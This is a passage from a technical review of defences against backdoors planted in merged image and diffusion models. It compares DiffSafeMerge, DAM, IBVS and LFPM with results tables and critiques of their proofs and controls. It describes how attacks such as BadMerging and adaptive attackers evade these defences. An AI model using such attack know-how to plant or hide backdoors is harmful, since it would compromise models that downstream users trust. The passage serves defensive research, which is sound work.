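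The strength sweep, the controls and the ablations together cover 22 versions of this one merge. The seven with an FID above 130 all had an ASR of at least 97.9%, while the 15 with an FID below 95 all had an ASR below 5%. The simplest explanation is that the result depended on the total amount of shrinkage, and that the versions that failed did not shrink enough. Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it would be stronger if they had measured how far each version moved from the intended merge. It also applies only to a merge where the backdoor and bad image quality went together.

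### An attacker who knows the score

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the defence calculates its risk score and trained a BadMerging source to work against it. They merged this source with a clean one on CIFAR-10 and left the defence unchanged. The ASR stayed at zero over three seeds. The FID was 52.5, compared with 49.6 for the ordinary attack.

This test is useful, but the controls make it hard to interpret. If shrinking everything equally toward the reference can stop BadMerging, the attack could fail even when the attacker completely hides their source's risk from the score. The result might then show that heavy shrinkage is robust, without showing that the score is hard to fool.

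Alternatively, training against the score may have damaged the backdoor. An and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their own defence against an attacker who included its removal step in the training. The attacker's two aims conflicted, and the attacker failed to create a working backdoor in the first place. Distinguishing these explanations for DiffSafeMerge would require the modified source's risk score and the ASR of the same merge without the defence. The published comparison gives the ASR only with the defence in place.

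*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends giving an attacker access to the full defence. Its guidelines concern adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, but the reasoning also applies to backdoor defences. It advises researchers to ask what attack could defeat a defence and then try it. For DiffSafeMerge, the obvious attack to try is a backdoor that still works after the source's share has fallen sharply. Another is the attack on the loss check described earlier, and an attacker who optimises against the score alone tests neither of these.

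The test also covered a single merge with one compromised source. The score ranks sources against each other, so an attacker who made their source look safer could cause the clean source to rank as the most suspicious, and the defence would then shrink it the most. The backdoor didn't survive in this test, but testing a merge whose clean source contributes something valuable would show whether such an attack could still do damage by weakening it.

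### Computing cost

GPU time averaged 16 minutes per merge, with a standard deviation of about 20 minutes over the 14 merges, so some must have taken far longer than the average. These times include scoring, building the five candidate models and checking their clean loss, but not exporting the clean images or making the final copy of the model. Peak GPU memory was about 3 GB, which fits on an ordinary consumer graphics card.

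Shrinking all the sources equally would avoid the scoring and leave only the five candidates to build and check, which would substantially reduce the work for a service that processes many merges. Scoring is worth the extra work if it preserves skills that equal shrinkage would lose, but nobody has yet tested DiffSafeMerge on a merge where that could happen.

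## Learned masks that reset parameters

Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, is designed for merges in which each source has a skill the others lack, as in the six-task CLIP merge described earlier. DiffSafeMerge shrinks whole blocks using fixed formulas, whereas DAM works on individual weights. It uses gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that also trains networks, to learn which weights to reset to the reference's values.

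### How the mask works

A mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for every weight in the network. DAM multiplies each task vector by the mask, so a 1 keeps the fine-tuning change to that weight and a 0 resets the weight to its reference value.

DAM uses one mask for all the sources. If a weight is dangerous in one source, every source loses its change to that weight, so DAM can't remove a compromised source's changes without also removing the other sources' changes to the same weights.

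During training, each entry in the mask works like a random switch:

m = sigmoid((x + log(u / (1 − u))) / T)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DAM learns x and draws u at random between 0 and 1, while T sets how sharply the switch flips. At x = 0, where training starts, keeping and resetting are equally likely. A large positive x almost always keeps the change, and a large negative x almost always resets it. Because the switch is soft, gradient descent can adjust x gradually.

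DAM then divides the masked task vectors by the mask's average value, so that they don't become too small to be useful. In the earlier half-and-half example, the task vectors held +0.4 and −0.2 at one weight. If the mask keeps that weight and the mask's average value is 0.8, they grow to +0.5 and −0.25, and the merged weight becomes 1.125 instead of 1.1. The same division enlarges the change to any backdoored weight that the mask misses. DiffSafeMerge avoids rescaling for a similar reason. However, DAM also adjusts the merge coefficients, which could offset the increase.

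### The training loop

DAM has no labels, so it judges a merged model by how confident its predictions are. A classifier gives each class a probability, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

L = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_c p_c(x_i) · log p_c(x_i)

Here p_c(x_i) is the probability of class c for image x_i, and n is the number of images. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09.

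Each round of training has four steps:

1. Apply the current mask to the task vectors and merge them.
2. Adjust the merge coefficients to lower the entropy on clean images from all the tasks.
3. For each task, adjust a single perturbation, a pattern added to every image of that task, so that it lowers the entropy too. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger.
4. Adjust the mask to lower the entropy on both the clean and the perturbed images.

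The second step means that DAM, like module switching, ignores the user's intended coefficients.

In the design, step 4 updates two masks. Yang and colleagues intend the first, M1, to find weights that several tasks share and where their changes interfere. They intend the second, M2, to find weights that react to the perturbation. DAM multiplies the masks together, so either one can reset a weight. Writing Di for the images of task i, δi for its perturbation and λ for the merge coefficients, the outer level of the objective is

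minimise over M1 and M2: Σ_i [ L(M1; λ*, Di) + α · L(M1 · M2; λ*, Di + δi*) ]

The starred quantities come from the inner level:

λ* minimises Σ_i L(M1; λ, Di)

δi* minimises L(M1 · M2; λ*, Di + δi)

The weight α (separate from the merge coefficients αi used earlier) sets how much the perturbed images count. A higher α favours safety over performance. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much safety a given α provides.

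In practice, Yang and colleagues set M1 = M2 to make the problem easier to solve. The method therefore has one mask and two losses, and the mask can't show whether a weight was reset because of interference or a suspected backdoor.

### Confident answers can be wrong

The second loss has a problem because entropy is low whenever the model is confident, whichever class it picks. If a perturbation makes the merged model 98% sure that every satellite image shows a river, the entropy is already close to zero, so the loss provides little training signal for the mask to reset parameters.

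In ordinary adversarial training, one step finds a perturbation that makes the model wrong, and the other trains the model to give the right label anyway, whereas DAM's perturbation and mask both lower the same entropy. A mask can do this by removing the backdoor, but also by keeping the backdoor and making its predictions more confident.

The clean images limit the damage, because the model must also make confident predictions on them with the same mask. But the objective doesn't require a perturbed image to keep the class predicted before the perturbation. Yang and colleagues could have compared the predictions with and without the perturbation, which needs no labels.

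### Does the perturbation resemble the trigger?

DAM also depends on the perturbation activating the same parts of the network as the real trigger. Yang and colleagues assume that adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors) have features similar to triggered images when the model contains a backdoor, but not when it is clean. They also assume that triggers shift a model's internal features in a fairly uniform direction, regardless of where the trigger is or how the attacker planted it. If so, one perturbation per task could substitute for many kinds of trigger.

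*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) partly supports the first assumption. Its defence trains a single backdoored classifier on adversarial examples. Against BadNets, a standard attack, it cut the ASR from 99.98% to zero, while accuracy fell from 45.4% to 40.0%. This shows that adversarial examples can help remove a backdoor from an unmerged model. However, DAM's perturbations differ from adversarial examples because DAM searches for inputs that produce confident predictions rather than errors. The evidence for a uniform shift comes from instruction-tuned language models, not image classifiers.

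*From Parameters to Feature Space* cites the same 2023 study as warning of a substantial gap between adversarial and backdoor samples. The two claims can both be true if the samples share some features and differ in others, but the defence would then work only where the overlap is large enough.

Tests on merged CLIP models suggest that the overlap depends on the attack. *From Parameters to Feature Space* applied Shared Adversarial Unlearning to models merged from six tasks. Against LoBAM, an attack on merges of lightweight adapters, the ASR on the target task fell from 86.1% to 7.3%. Against BadMerging, it fell only from 98.4% to 63.0%, and average accuracy dropped from 63.6% to 47.0%. When the attacker adapted the BadMerging backdoor to resist another defence, the ASR stayed at 99.2%. These tests didn't include DAM, so they are better evidence about its assumption than about its performance.

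DAM's search may also produce a poor stand-in for the trigger. In the published pseudocode, each perturbation restarts from zero in every round and gets a single gradient step before it is used to learn the mask. Methods for reconstructing a trigger usually involve a much more extensive search. DAM's perturbations do have one advantage over DiffSafeMerge's fixed probes, because they adapt to the model under test.

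### Results against ordinary merging

Yang and colleagues tested DAM on the same six image tasks as in their earlier merge. They used two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, and two attacks, BadViT and the TrojViT attack from that merge. They compromised one, two or four of the six sources.

The table compares DAM with Concrete, an ordinary merging method that also learns a mask but uses only clean images. Concrete had the highest accuracy of the ordinary methods in six of the seven tests. Accuracy is averaged over all six tasks, and ASR over the tasks whose sources were compromised. The "clean" column gives the ASR of unmerged models without backdoors. All figures are percentages.

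| Compromised sources | Accuracy, Concrete | Accuracy, DAM | ASR, clean | ASR, Concrete | ASR, DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, satellite | 85.9 | 85.2 | 33.2 | 70.8 | 64.5 |
| Aerial (BadViT), satellite | 86.9 | 85.4 | 33.2 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| Digits, cars | 87.2 | 86.1 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| House numbers, textures | 87.0 | 85.7 | 29.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| Textures only | 87.1 | 86.8 | 22.8 | 31.3 | 24.3 |
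| Digits, cars, aerial, satellite | 86.6 | 85.9 | 22.4 | 44.5 | 34.0 |
| Aerial, satellite (larger CLIP) | 93.4 | 92.3 | 9.4 | 25.2 | 22.8 |

These results match Yang and colleagues' main claim that DAM lowers the attack success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. But in the first two tests, the attack still worked more than half the time on the affected tasks.

The clean column again gives a rough floor for ASR. In the test with digits and cars, Concrete was already within 0.1 points of the clean models, leaving almost nothing to remove. When only the texture source was compromised, DAM brought the ASR on textures close to the clean level, its best result against a backdoor that ordinary merging had left partly working.

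Averages over two tasks can also hide a failure on one of them. In the first test, DAM's ASR for satellite images was 85.6%, compared with 95.7% for Concrete and 24.4% for the clean model. For aerial images, DAM's ASR was 43.4%, close to the clean model's 42.1%, but most of that reduction came from ordinary merging, which had already lowered the ASR to 46.0%.

The loss in accuracy was also uneven. Accuracy on cars fell from 75.0% with Concrete to 69.3% with DAM, although the car source was clean. Someone who wanted the merged model for recognising cars would lose 5.7 points, much more than the 0.7-point average.

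DAM did little to prevent backdoor transfer to tasks with clean sources. In the first test, the ASR on house numbers was 47.1% with DAM, compared with 44.7% with Concrete and 36.2% for the clean model. When only the texture source was compromised, the ASR on satellite images was 55.4% with DAM and 56.6% with Concrete, both more than twice the clean model's rate. However, DAM reduced the ASR on house numbers in that merge from 51.3% to 34.6%.

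The size of DAM's benefit depends on the method it is compared with. AdaMerging, an ordinary merging method, fits the coefficients by entropy, as DAM does in its second step, but uses no mask. In the test with four compromised sources, AdaMerging's ASR on the affected tasks was 41.6%, lower than Concrete's 44.5%. DAM's advantage is therefore 7.6 points over AdaMerging, compared with 10.6 over Concrete.

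Extra clean models helped more than the mask. Yang and colleagues repeated the merges with an additional clean model for every task that had a compromised source. With two compromised sources, DAM's ASR over all six tasks fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, close to the 24.8% for separate clean models. Plain averaging of the same enlarged set gave an ASR of 29.5% and was two points less accurate than DAM. A user who can find a second model for each task should probably add it first, although they wouldn't know which models were clean.

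Yang and colleagues also used BadMerging to attack DAM's merges. The average ASR over all six tasks rose only from 35.8% to 36.4% with two compromised sources, and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. They conclude that DAM defends against this attack. The small rise doesn't show how much of the resistance came from DAM, so a figure for BadMerging against an ordinary merge in the same set-up would make the conclusion easier to judge. The average could also hide a large increase on one task.

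Every merge in these tables contained at least one compromised source. DAM's cost when all the sources are clean therefore remains unknown.

### What each mask contributes

Yang and colleagues removed each mask in turn. The figures are averages over all six tasks.

| Variant | Accuracy, two compromised | ASR, two compromised | Accuracy, four compromised | ASR, four compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
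| Both masks | 85.2% | 35.8% | 85.9% | 36.1% |
| M1 only | 85.9% | 37.7% | 86.6% | 44.8% |
| M2 only | 80.3% | 37.0% | 80.2% | 40.1% |
| Neither | 85.5% | 37.1% | 85.6% | 40.7% |

M2 is the mask for backdoors, but M2 alone barely lowered the ASR compared with using no mask, and it lowered accuracy by about five points. M1 alone improved accuracy slightly but raised the ASR by four points when four sources were compromised. Only using both masks together clearly reduced the ASR.

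The full method uses one mask for both jobs, although the table's labels suggest two. Yang and colleagues say that M1 alone is similar to Concrete, and that M2 alone amounts to running AdaMerging on perturbed images. The comparison therefore shows that training on clean and perturbed images together works better than training on either alone. It doesn't show that the mask found the weights responsible for the backdoor. One could test that directly by resetting the weights that DAM selected in a compromised source model and comparing the result with resetting an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

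### What the Pareto theorem proves

Yang and colleagues support the balance between accuracy and safety with a theorem about the Pareto front, the set of masks that no other mask beats on both measures. For example, a mask with 86% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 36% is on the front if every mask with higher accuracy has an ASR of at least 36%.

The theorem states that such a front exists. In their proof, Yang and colleagues suppose the opposite, that for every mask there is another that is better on both measures. Repeatedly moving to a better mask then gives an endless sequence. They argue that this sequence must approach a limiting mask because performance and safety can't exceed 100%. By assumption, some other mask would beat the limiting one, and they treat this as a contradiction.

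The argument has a gap, because bounded scores ensure that the scores converge but not that the masks producing them do. The argument also needs further conditions, such as scores that change smoothly with the mask. The conclusion still holds in practice, because accuracy and ASR on a finite set of images can take only finitely many values, and any finite list of pairs contains at least one that no other pair beats on both.

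The theorem establishes very little about DAM because a front exists for any merging method with adjustable settings, including a bad one. The best point on the front could have an ASR of 5% or 60%, and the theorem provides no way to find it.

A second argument is meant to show that DAM reaches the Pareto front. Minimising a weighted sum of two losses gives a Pareto-optimal result if both losses are convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two settings never exceeds the average of the losses at those settings. Entropy is not convex even in a simple case. Suppose changing a setting moves a two-class prediction steadily from 99% for one class to 99% for the other. Halfway, the prediction is 50:50 and entropy is at its highest. Gradient descent could settle at either end, and one of the two classes could be the attacker's target.

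Even a perfect solution would be optimal only for the entropies that DAM measures, while the user cares about accuracy and ASR. Confident predictions can still lower accuracy and raise ASR. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They show that DAM balanced accuracy and ASR better than the compared methods, but they don't rule out a better mask.

### Tuning on the test images

DAM learns its coefficients, perturbations and mask from unlabelled test images of each task. Yang and colleagues then measure accuracy on the same images and ASR on triggered versions of them. Although DAM doesn't use the labels, its results may be better than they would be on new images. Testing it on images held back from tuning would show whether they are.

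The comparison with Concrete and AdaMerging is fair in this respect because both also tune on unlabelled data. Plain averaging uses no data, which explains some of the gap between its 71.5% accuracy with two compromised sources and the accuracy of the other methods.

A user with a steady supply of images for every task could tune DAM in the same way, which takes 35 minutes on one graphics processor. But if the images came from outside and some carried the trigger, lowering the entropy on them would make the model more confident in the attacker's target. Yang and colleagues assume that both the tuning inputs and the reference are clean.

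### Why DAM doesn't carry over to diffusion models

An unconditional diffusion model gives no class probabilities, so DAM has no entropy to minimise. Zhang and colleagues call DAM the closest earlier method to DiffSafeMerge, but they argue that replacing DAM's entropy with denoising loss would not reproduce DiffSafeMerge.

Adapting DAM to diffusion models would affect every part of its loop. DAM adds its perturbation to a finished image, whereas a diffusion model sees mixtures of image and noise at many denoising steps. The designer would have to decide whether to perturb the image or the noise, at which denoising steps, and whether to use the same pattern at each. The mask's loss would need a rule for combining those steps, since a weight might matter for a backdoor at one noise level and for ordinary images at another. Zhang and colleagues also say that how DAM modifies the sources would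 have to be redefined. Their service fixes the merge coefficients in advance, while DAM fits them as part of the defence.

A diffusion version could use denoising loss to reward correct answers instead of confident ones, because the defender knows the added noise. This would remove one weakness, but the method would still have to find a good stand-in for the trigger. Yang and colleagues say their second mask has the same aim as trigger inversion, which the rules of DiffSafeMerge exclude.

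Zhang and colleagues chose not to report results for an unvalidated redesigned version. This is reasonable, but it leaves no direct comparison between learning a perturbation and using fixed probes on the same merge.

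## Vectors that cancel the backdoor

DiffSafeMerge and DAM both look for the parts of a merge that might contain a backdoor and move them toward the reference. A defender can instead leave every source in place and add a vector that cancels the backdoor, without working out which source is compromised. It is hard to find such a vector without having seen the backdoor.

### A backdoor as a vector

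Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat a backdoor as a skill that someone can add to a model or subtract from it. Suppose two people fine-tune the same reference for the same task, and only one of them plants a backdoor. The difference between their models is the backdoor vector:

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

If a weight is 1.5 in the backdoored model and 1.4 in the clean one, the vector's value at that position is +0.1. The subtraction cancels most of what both models learned about the task, leaving the backdoor and the random differences between the two training runs. When Pawlak and colleagues added increasing multiples of such a vector to a clean model, the ASR rose steeply while accuracy stayed about the same.

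Subtraction works very well when the defender knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned single backdoored CLIP models a little further on 2,000 triggered images. They treated the resulting change in each model's weights as the direction of the backdoor and subtracted a multiple of it. Across three datasets and three attacks, the ASR fell from 91–100% to 2% or less, and the models kept about 95% or more of their accuracy. When the trigger is unknown, they first reconstruct a substitute, the kind of search that DiffSafeMerge rules out.

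### Subtracting a backdoor the defender made

Pawlak and colleagues avoid that search by using a backdoor of the defender's own. They call the method Injection Backdoor Vector Subtraction, or IBVS:

1. Choose a simple trigger, such as a white square, and any suitable dataset.
2. Fine-tune two copies of the reference on that dataset, one with the backdoor and one without.
3. Subtract the clean copy from the backdoored one to get v.
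4. Subtract a multiple of v from the merge, giving θ0 + Σ αiΔi − λv.

None of these steps uses the attacker's trigger, target or source. The method can work only if the attacker's backdoor shares something with the white square.

Pawlak and colleagues think it often does, because of how attackers choose triggers for merging. They call a trigger inherent if the attacker tailored it to a weakness the reference already has, as BadMerging does. An injected trigger is an arbitrary pattern that has no effect until a model learns it. Models fine-tuned from the reference inherit its weaknesses. In their tests, inherent triggers worked even on merges made entirely of clean sources, while injected triggers had no effect without a compromised source.

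Backdoors that exploit the same weaknesses should change the weights in similar ways. The cosine similarity between BadMerging vectors averaged 0.60 to 0.72 on three datasets, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for vectors from BadNets, which uses injected triggers. Between BadMerging and BadNets vectors, it was 0.50 to 0.67. Adding a small multiple of a BadNets vector also raised BadMerging's attack success rate, which suggests that subtracting one should lower it.

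The cosines alone are weaker evidence than they look. If two backdoor vectors come from subtracting the same clean model, both contain the random variation from that model's training. Even if the vectors contained only random differences of equal size, their cosine would be about 0.5. The effect on ASR is harder to explain this way, although subtracting the difference between two clean models would be a useful control.

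Even when v is truly similar to the attacker's vector, subtracting it cancels only part of the backdoor. Suppose the attacker's vector has a length of 0.10 in the merge and a cosine of 0.6 with v. Subtracting v scaled to the same length removes 0.06 of the attacker's vector and leaves 0.04. It also moves the model by 0.08 in a direction orthogonal to that vector, and some of that movement may damage clean skills.

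IBVS should work less well when the attacker's trigger doesn't exploit the reference, but Pawlak and colleagues tested it only against inherent triggers. An ordinary injected trigger is a small threat in a large merge, with an attack success rate below 0.3% when merged with nine clean sources. But a strengthened version that they also made reached 100% in merges of six models, and there are no results for IBVS against it.

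Inherent triggers are also a problem for defences that fall back on the reference. If the reference responds to the trigger, shrinking a source toward the reference can't fully remove the response, even if nobody has tampered with the reference.

### How much subtraction removed

The table shows the main results for IBVS against BadMerging. Each merged model is the average of ten CLIP models fine-tuned for the same task, one of which was compromised. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

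| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet100 | ASR, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 27.3 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| White square, λ = 0.3 | 89.6 | 20.7 | 85.5 | 66.8 |
| Another fixed pattern, λ = 0.3 | 89.6 | 16.6 | 85.6 | 65.3 |
| IBVS, λ = 0.5 | 89.1 | 11.1 | 85.2 | 50.7 |

Subtraction lowered accuracy by less than one point, but on ImageNet100 the attack still worked half the time at the highest strength, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

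The defence was weaker still against an attacker who combined several backdoors into one. At a strength of 0.3, the ASR on CIFAR-100 fell from 97.2% to 94.7% with the white square and to 89.2% with the other pattern. On ImageNet100, the ASR stayed above 99%. Larger image encoders gave mixed results. With ViT-L/14, a strength of 0.5 cut the ASR of the same combined attack from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet100.

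Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline for further work, not a final solution, and these figures support this. The defender has to choose λ without seeing the ASR, as with the strength in DiffSafeMerge.

The subtraction may reduce accuracy more when the merged models have different skills. In the tests above, nine clean sources all supported the skill that the subtraction might damage. *From Parameters to Feature Space* reports a test of IBVS on six CLIP models with different tasks, using a strength of 2, four times the highest in the table. The ASR of BadMerging fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. With ViT-L/14, the ASR rose from 85.0% to 90.3%.

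The researchers who ran these tests were proposing a rival method. They say they tuned the strength to balance backdoor removal against accuracy. Results at several strengths would show whether IBVS has a better setting for this kind of merge.

### Training a vector to oppose the backdoor

*From Parameters to Feature Space* introduced the rival method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The defender trains a new model to resist backdoors and merges it with the suspect merge, instead of subtracting a backdoor the defender created. The training uses 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, which need not relate to the sources' tasks.

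The defender has no triggered images to train on, so LFPM first makes a substitute for them. Each CLIP image embedding contains 512 numbers, called features. The defender looks for 16 directions among these features that lead to the wrong class when used alone, while the rest still give the right class. This is meant to separate features that a backdoor might use from those that describe the picture.

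The next step is to learn a visual prompt, a small set of numbers that the network processes together with an image. The defender adjusts the prompt to meet three conditions:

- It should change the merged model's features strongly along the 16 suspicious directions.
- It should leave the other features almost unchanged in the reference, which serves as a clean comparison.
- It should push different images toward similar features, because triggered images tend to cluster together.

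A prompt that meets these conditions behaves like a trigger in some respects, but the defender never learns what the real trigger looks like. DAM's perturbations serve a similar purpose. However, LFPM has labels, so it can train the new model to answer correctly when the prompt is present, whereas DAM can only reward confident answers.

The mathematical justification for the 16 directions doesn't quite match how they are trained. According to a lemma in the paper, a disturbance leaves every class score unchanged only if it moves the features in directions that the final scoring step ignores. A backdoor confined to those directions couldn't change the prediction. The 16 directions are instead trained to favour wrong classes, which makes them a more plausible place to find a backdoor.

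The defender then trains the new model, which starts as a copy of the reference, to classify the photographs correctly with and without the prompt. After this stage, the defender merges it with the suspect model and trains it further. In each round, the defender looks for the small change to the prompt that causes the most errors, then adjusts the new model so that mixtures of its features and the suspect model's features still give the right class.

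Writing Δm for the task vector of the suspect merge and Δnew for that of the new model, the final model is

θ = θ0 + (1 − α)Δm + αΔnew

The result is the suspect merge at α = 0 and the new model at α = 1. The main experiments use α = 0.5 against BadMerging, so the two models contribute equally.

### Cross-task linearity

LFPM trains on mixtures of features but delivers a mixture of weights. It relies on the two giving similar results, a property called cross-task linearity. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, define it for two models, θi and θj, fine-tuned from the same ancestor:

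f(αθi + (1 − α)θj) ≈ αf(θi) + (1 − α)f(θj)

Here f gives a network's features at a particular layer, and the relation should hold at every layer and for any α from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues compared both sides on image and text models that had learned different tasks, and found that the features had nearly the same direction and length. They note that the property may not hold for arbitrary networks and suggest that shared pre-training is an important cause of it.

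Suppose that, on a triggered photo, the suspect merge scores the target class 4 points above the correct one, and the new model scores it 6 points below. If features mix in proportion, the class scores do too, because the final scoring step is linear. At α = 0.5, the target ends up 1 point below the correct class (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1), so the attack fails. At α = 0.1, the target is still 3 points above, and the defender needs an α above 0.4 to bring it below the correct class.

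The relation is only approximate, and the deviation bound described earlier limits the error:

‖deviation‖ ≤ α(1 − α)λ‖δ‖² / 2

As before, ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and λ limits the curvature of the features (this λ isn't the strength λ in IBVS).

| α | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 × λ‖δ‖² |
| 0.5 | 0.125 × λ‖δ‖² |

The limit is almost three times as large at α = 0.5 as at 0.1. (The paper's main text implies a factor of 0.25 at the midpoint, but its derivation gives 0.125.) Although the error is small at α = 0.1, such a low value is little use to the defender because the model keeps 90% of the suspect task vector. The limit is symmetrical, so it is also 0.045 at α = 0.9, where the new model has most of the weight. LFPM therefore concentrates its training on values between 0.9 and 1.

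Training moves the two models apart, which loosens the bound. The squared distance between them grew from 0.33 to 6.85 over five passes through the photographs. The measured curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22, so the product of squared distance and curvature stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the measured curvature is that of the training loss near the new model, while the bound depends on the greatest curvature of the features anywhere between the two models.

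In a direct check after training, the relation held only for α between about 0.6 and 1. The BadMerging experiments use 0.5, just outside that range, so the theory explains the design of LFPM better than it explains those results. The evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

### Results with full fine-tuning and LoRA

The main experiments merge six CLIP classifiers. The compromised one classifies CIFAR-100 images, and the attacker's target belongs to another contributor's task, recognising cars. The other four classify scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets.

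BadMerging attacks models whose developers fine-tuned all the weights of the image encoder. LoBAM attacks source models fine-tuned with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Against LoBAM, the defences also used LoRA, and LFPM used an α of 0.8.

The comparison includes IBVS, Shared Adversarial Unlearning, SAM and PAM. The last two are training methods that look for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. SAM and PAM both received the prompted images from LFPM. Accuracy is the average over six tasks and ASR is for the car task, both in percent.

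| Defence | Accuracy, BadMerging | ASR, BadMerging | Accuracy, LoBAM | ASR, LoBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 98.4 | 58.4 | 86.1 |
| IBVS | 42.9 | 64.2 | 38.8 | 8.6 |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 47.0 | 63.0 | 49.2 | 7.3 |
| SAM | 40.6 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 3.2 |
| PAM | 46.7 | 4.4 | 52.2 | 3.1 |
| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 3.8 |

LFPM clearly did best against BadMerging. Against LoBAM, it had no real advantage over SAM, which was slightly less accurate but had a slightly lower ASR. The prompted images may account for much of the protection against LoBAM, since the three best methods all used them.

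The trigger also disrupted tasks that the attacker wasn't targeting. In the undefended BadMerging merge, adding the trigger changed the prediction for 70% of images from the other five tasks. LFPM reduced this to 10%.

The developer of the unmerged car model didn't plant a backdoor, yet the BadMerging trigger produced the target class in 79.3% of cases. This fits the finding by Pawlak and colleagues that inherent triggers exploit weaknesses in the pre-trained model. LFPM brought the ASR down to 0.5%, reparing both a weakness that existed before the attack and whatever the attacker had added.

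LFPM also worked when the clean source had no such weakness. With ViT-L/14, the clean car model responded to the trigger 0.4% of the time and the undefended merge 85.0% of the time. LFPM cut the merge's rate to 0.9%, and average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.9%.

Several other tests gave similar results:

- With two compromised sources and two targets, the average ASR fell from 91.9% to 5.3%, and accuracy from 69.0% to 67.7%.
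- With three other merging methods, including plain averaging, the ASR fell from above 96% to about 1%.
- With two other sets of six tasks, LFPM brought BadMerging down to 2.4% and 10.4%. The second figure is close to the 10.6% of a clean model, because that task has only ten classes.
- An attacker who knew about both the feature separation and the mixing raised the ASR under LFPM from 0.5% to 2.4%.

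*From Parameters to Feature Space* also measures the ASR for every α between 0 and 1 and calculates the area under the curve, which it calls Path-ASR. LFPM had the smallest area of the methods tested, against both BadMerging and LoBAM. If a method works over a wide range of α, the defender doesn't have to choose α as precisely. No method can be safe over the whole range, since α = 0 returns the undefended merge.

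### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation on the BadMerging merge removed one component at a time.

| Variant | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.7% | 1.1% |
| No separation of suspicious features | 55.2% | 3.9% |
| No worst-case changes to the prompt | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| No training on mixtures | 61.6% | 39.9% |

Training on mixtures matters most. Without it, the attack still worked 40% of the time, although accuracy was three points higher. Separating the features mainly protects accuracy. The worst-case changes to the prompt made little difference to the target task, but on the other tasks they reduced the share of predictions that the trigger changed from 20% to 15%.

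### The new vector or plain shrinkage?

LFPM adds αΔnew and multiplies the whole suspect task vector by 1 − α. This reduces every source's contribution by half at α = 0.5 and by four-fifths at α = 0.8. Shrinking everything equally was enough to stop BadMerging in a diffusion merge, so some of the protection attributed to the new vector could come from the shrinkage.

The obvious control is θ0 + (1 − α)Δm, the same formula without the new vector. *From Parameters to Feature Space* doesn't include this control, so its results show that the combination works but not how much scaling Δm and adding the new vector each contribute.

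Shrinkage alone seems unlikely to have stopped BadMerging at α = 0.5, given another of the paper's results. Before applying any defence, the researchers merged the six sources both by task arithmetic and by plain averaging, which gives each source a coefficient of one sixth, or 0.17. If their task arithmetic used the coefficient of 0.3 from the original BadMerging tests, averaging made the merge a little under half smaller. Yet the ASR fell only from 98.4% with task arithmetic to 96.4% with averaging.

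Shrinkage may explain much of the lost accuracy, however:

| Task | Task arithmetic | Plain average | Task arithmetic with LFPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Cars | 58.1% | 58.2% | 55.2% |
| Scenes | 65.0% | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Satellite images | 62.2% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43.1% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Pets | 85.4% | 86.1% | 85.1% |

LFPM lost about 17 points on satellite images and 10 on traffic signs, almost exactly as much as averaging. These images look least like the ImageNet photographs used to train the new vector, so the vector probably did little to restore the skills that shrinkage had weakened. On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday objects, LFPM avoided averaging's five-point loss.

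This comparison doesn't cover LoBAM, where an α of 0.8 shrinks the sources much more and plain shrinkage could account for more of the effect. The amount of shrinkage is also uncertain in both settings. The defender merges the new model with the suspect one partway through training, so Δnew may contain some of Δm. If that merge used equal shares, the new model would contain half of Δm when training resumed. At α = 0.5, the final model could then contain up to 75% of the original task vector instead of 50%, depending on how much the later training changed.

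For the same reason, the ablation without training on mixtures can't replace a shrinkage control. Its ASR of 40% might mean that shrinkage and a simpler vector aren't enough, or that the simpler vector still contained more of the backdoor. A second control could replace Δnew with an ordinary ImageNet task vector, trained without prompts. That would show whether the vector has to oppose the backdoor or any additional clean task would work.

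### Compared with scoring the sources

IBVS and LFPM don't need to decide which source's contribution to cut, which is the most fragile step in DiffSafeMerge. They therefore can't wrongly cut a clean source because it reacts strongly to a probe, or miss a compromised one because it looks safer than the others. They can also work against several attackers at once, as the test of LFPM with two compromised sources showed. Both methods keep the sources in the proportions the user chose, although LFPM reduces their total share.

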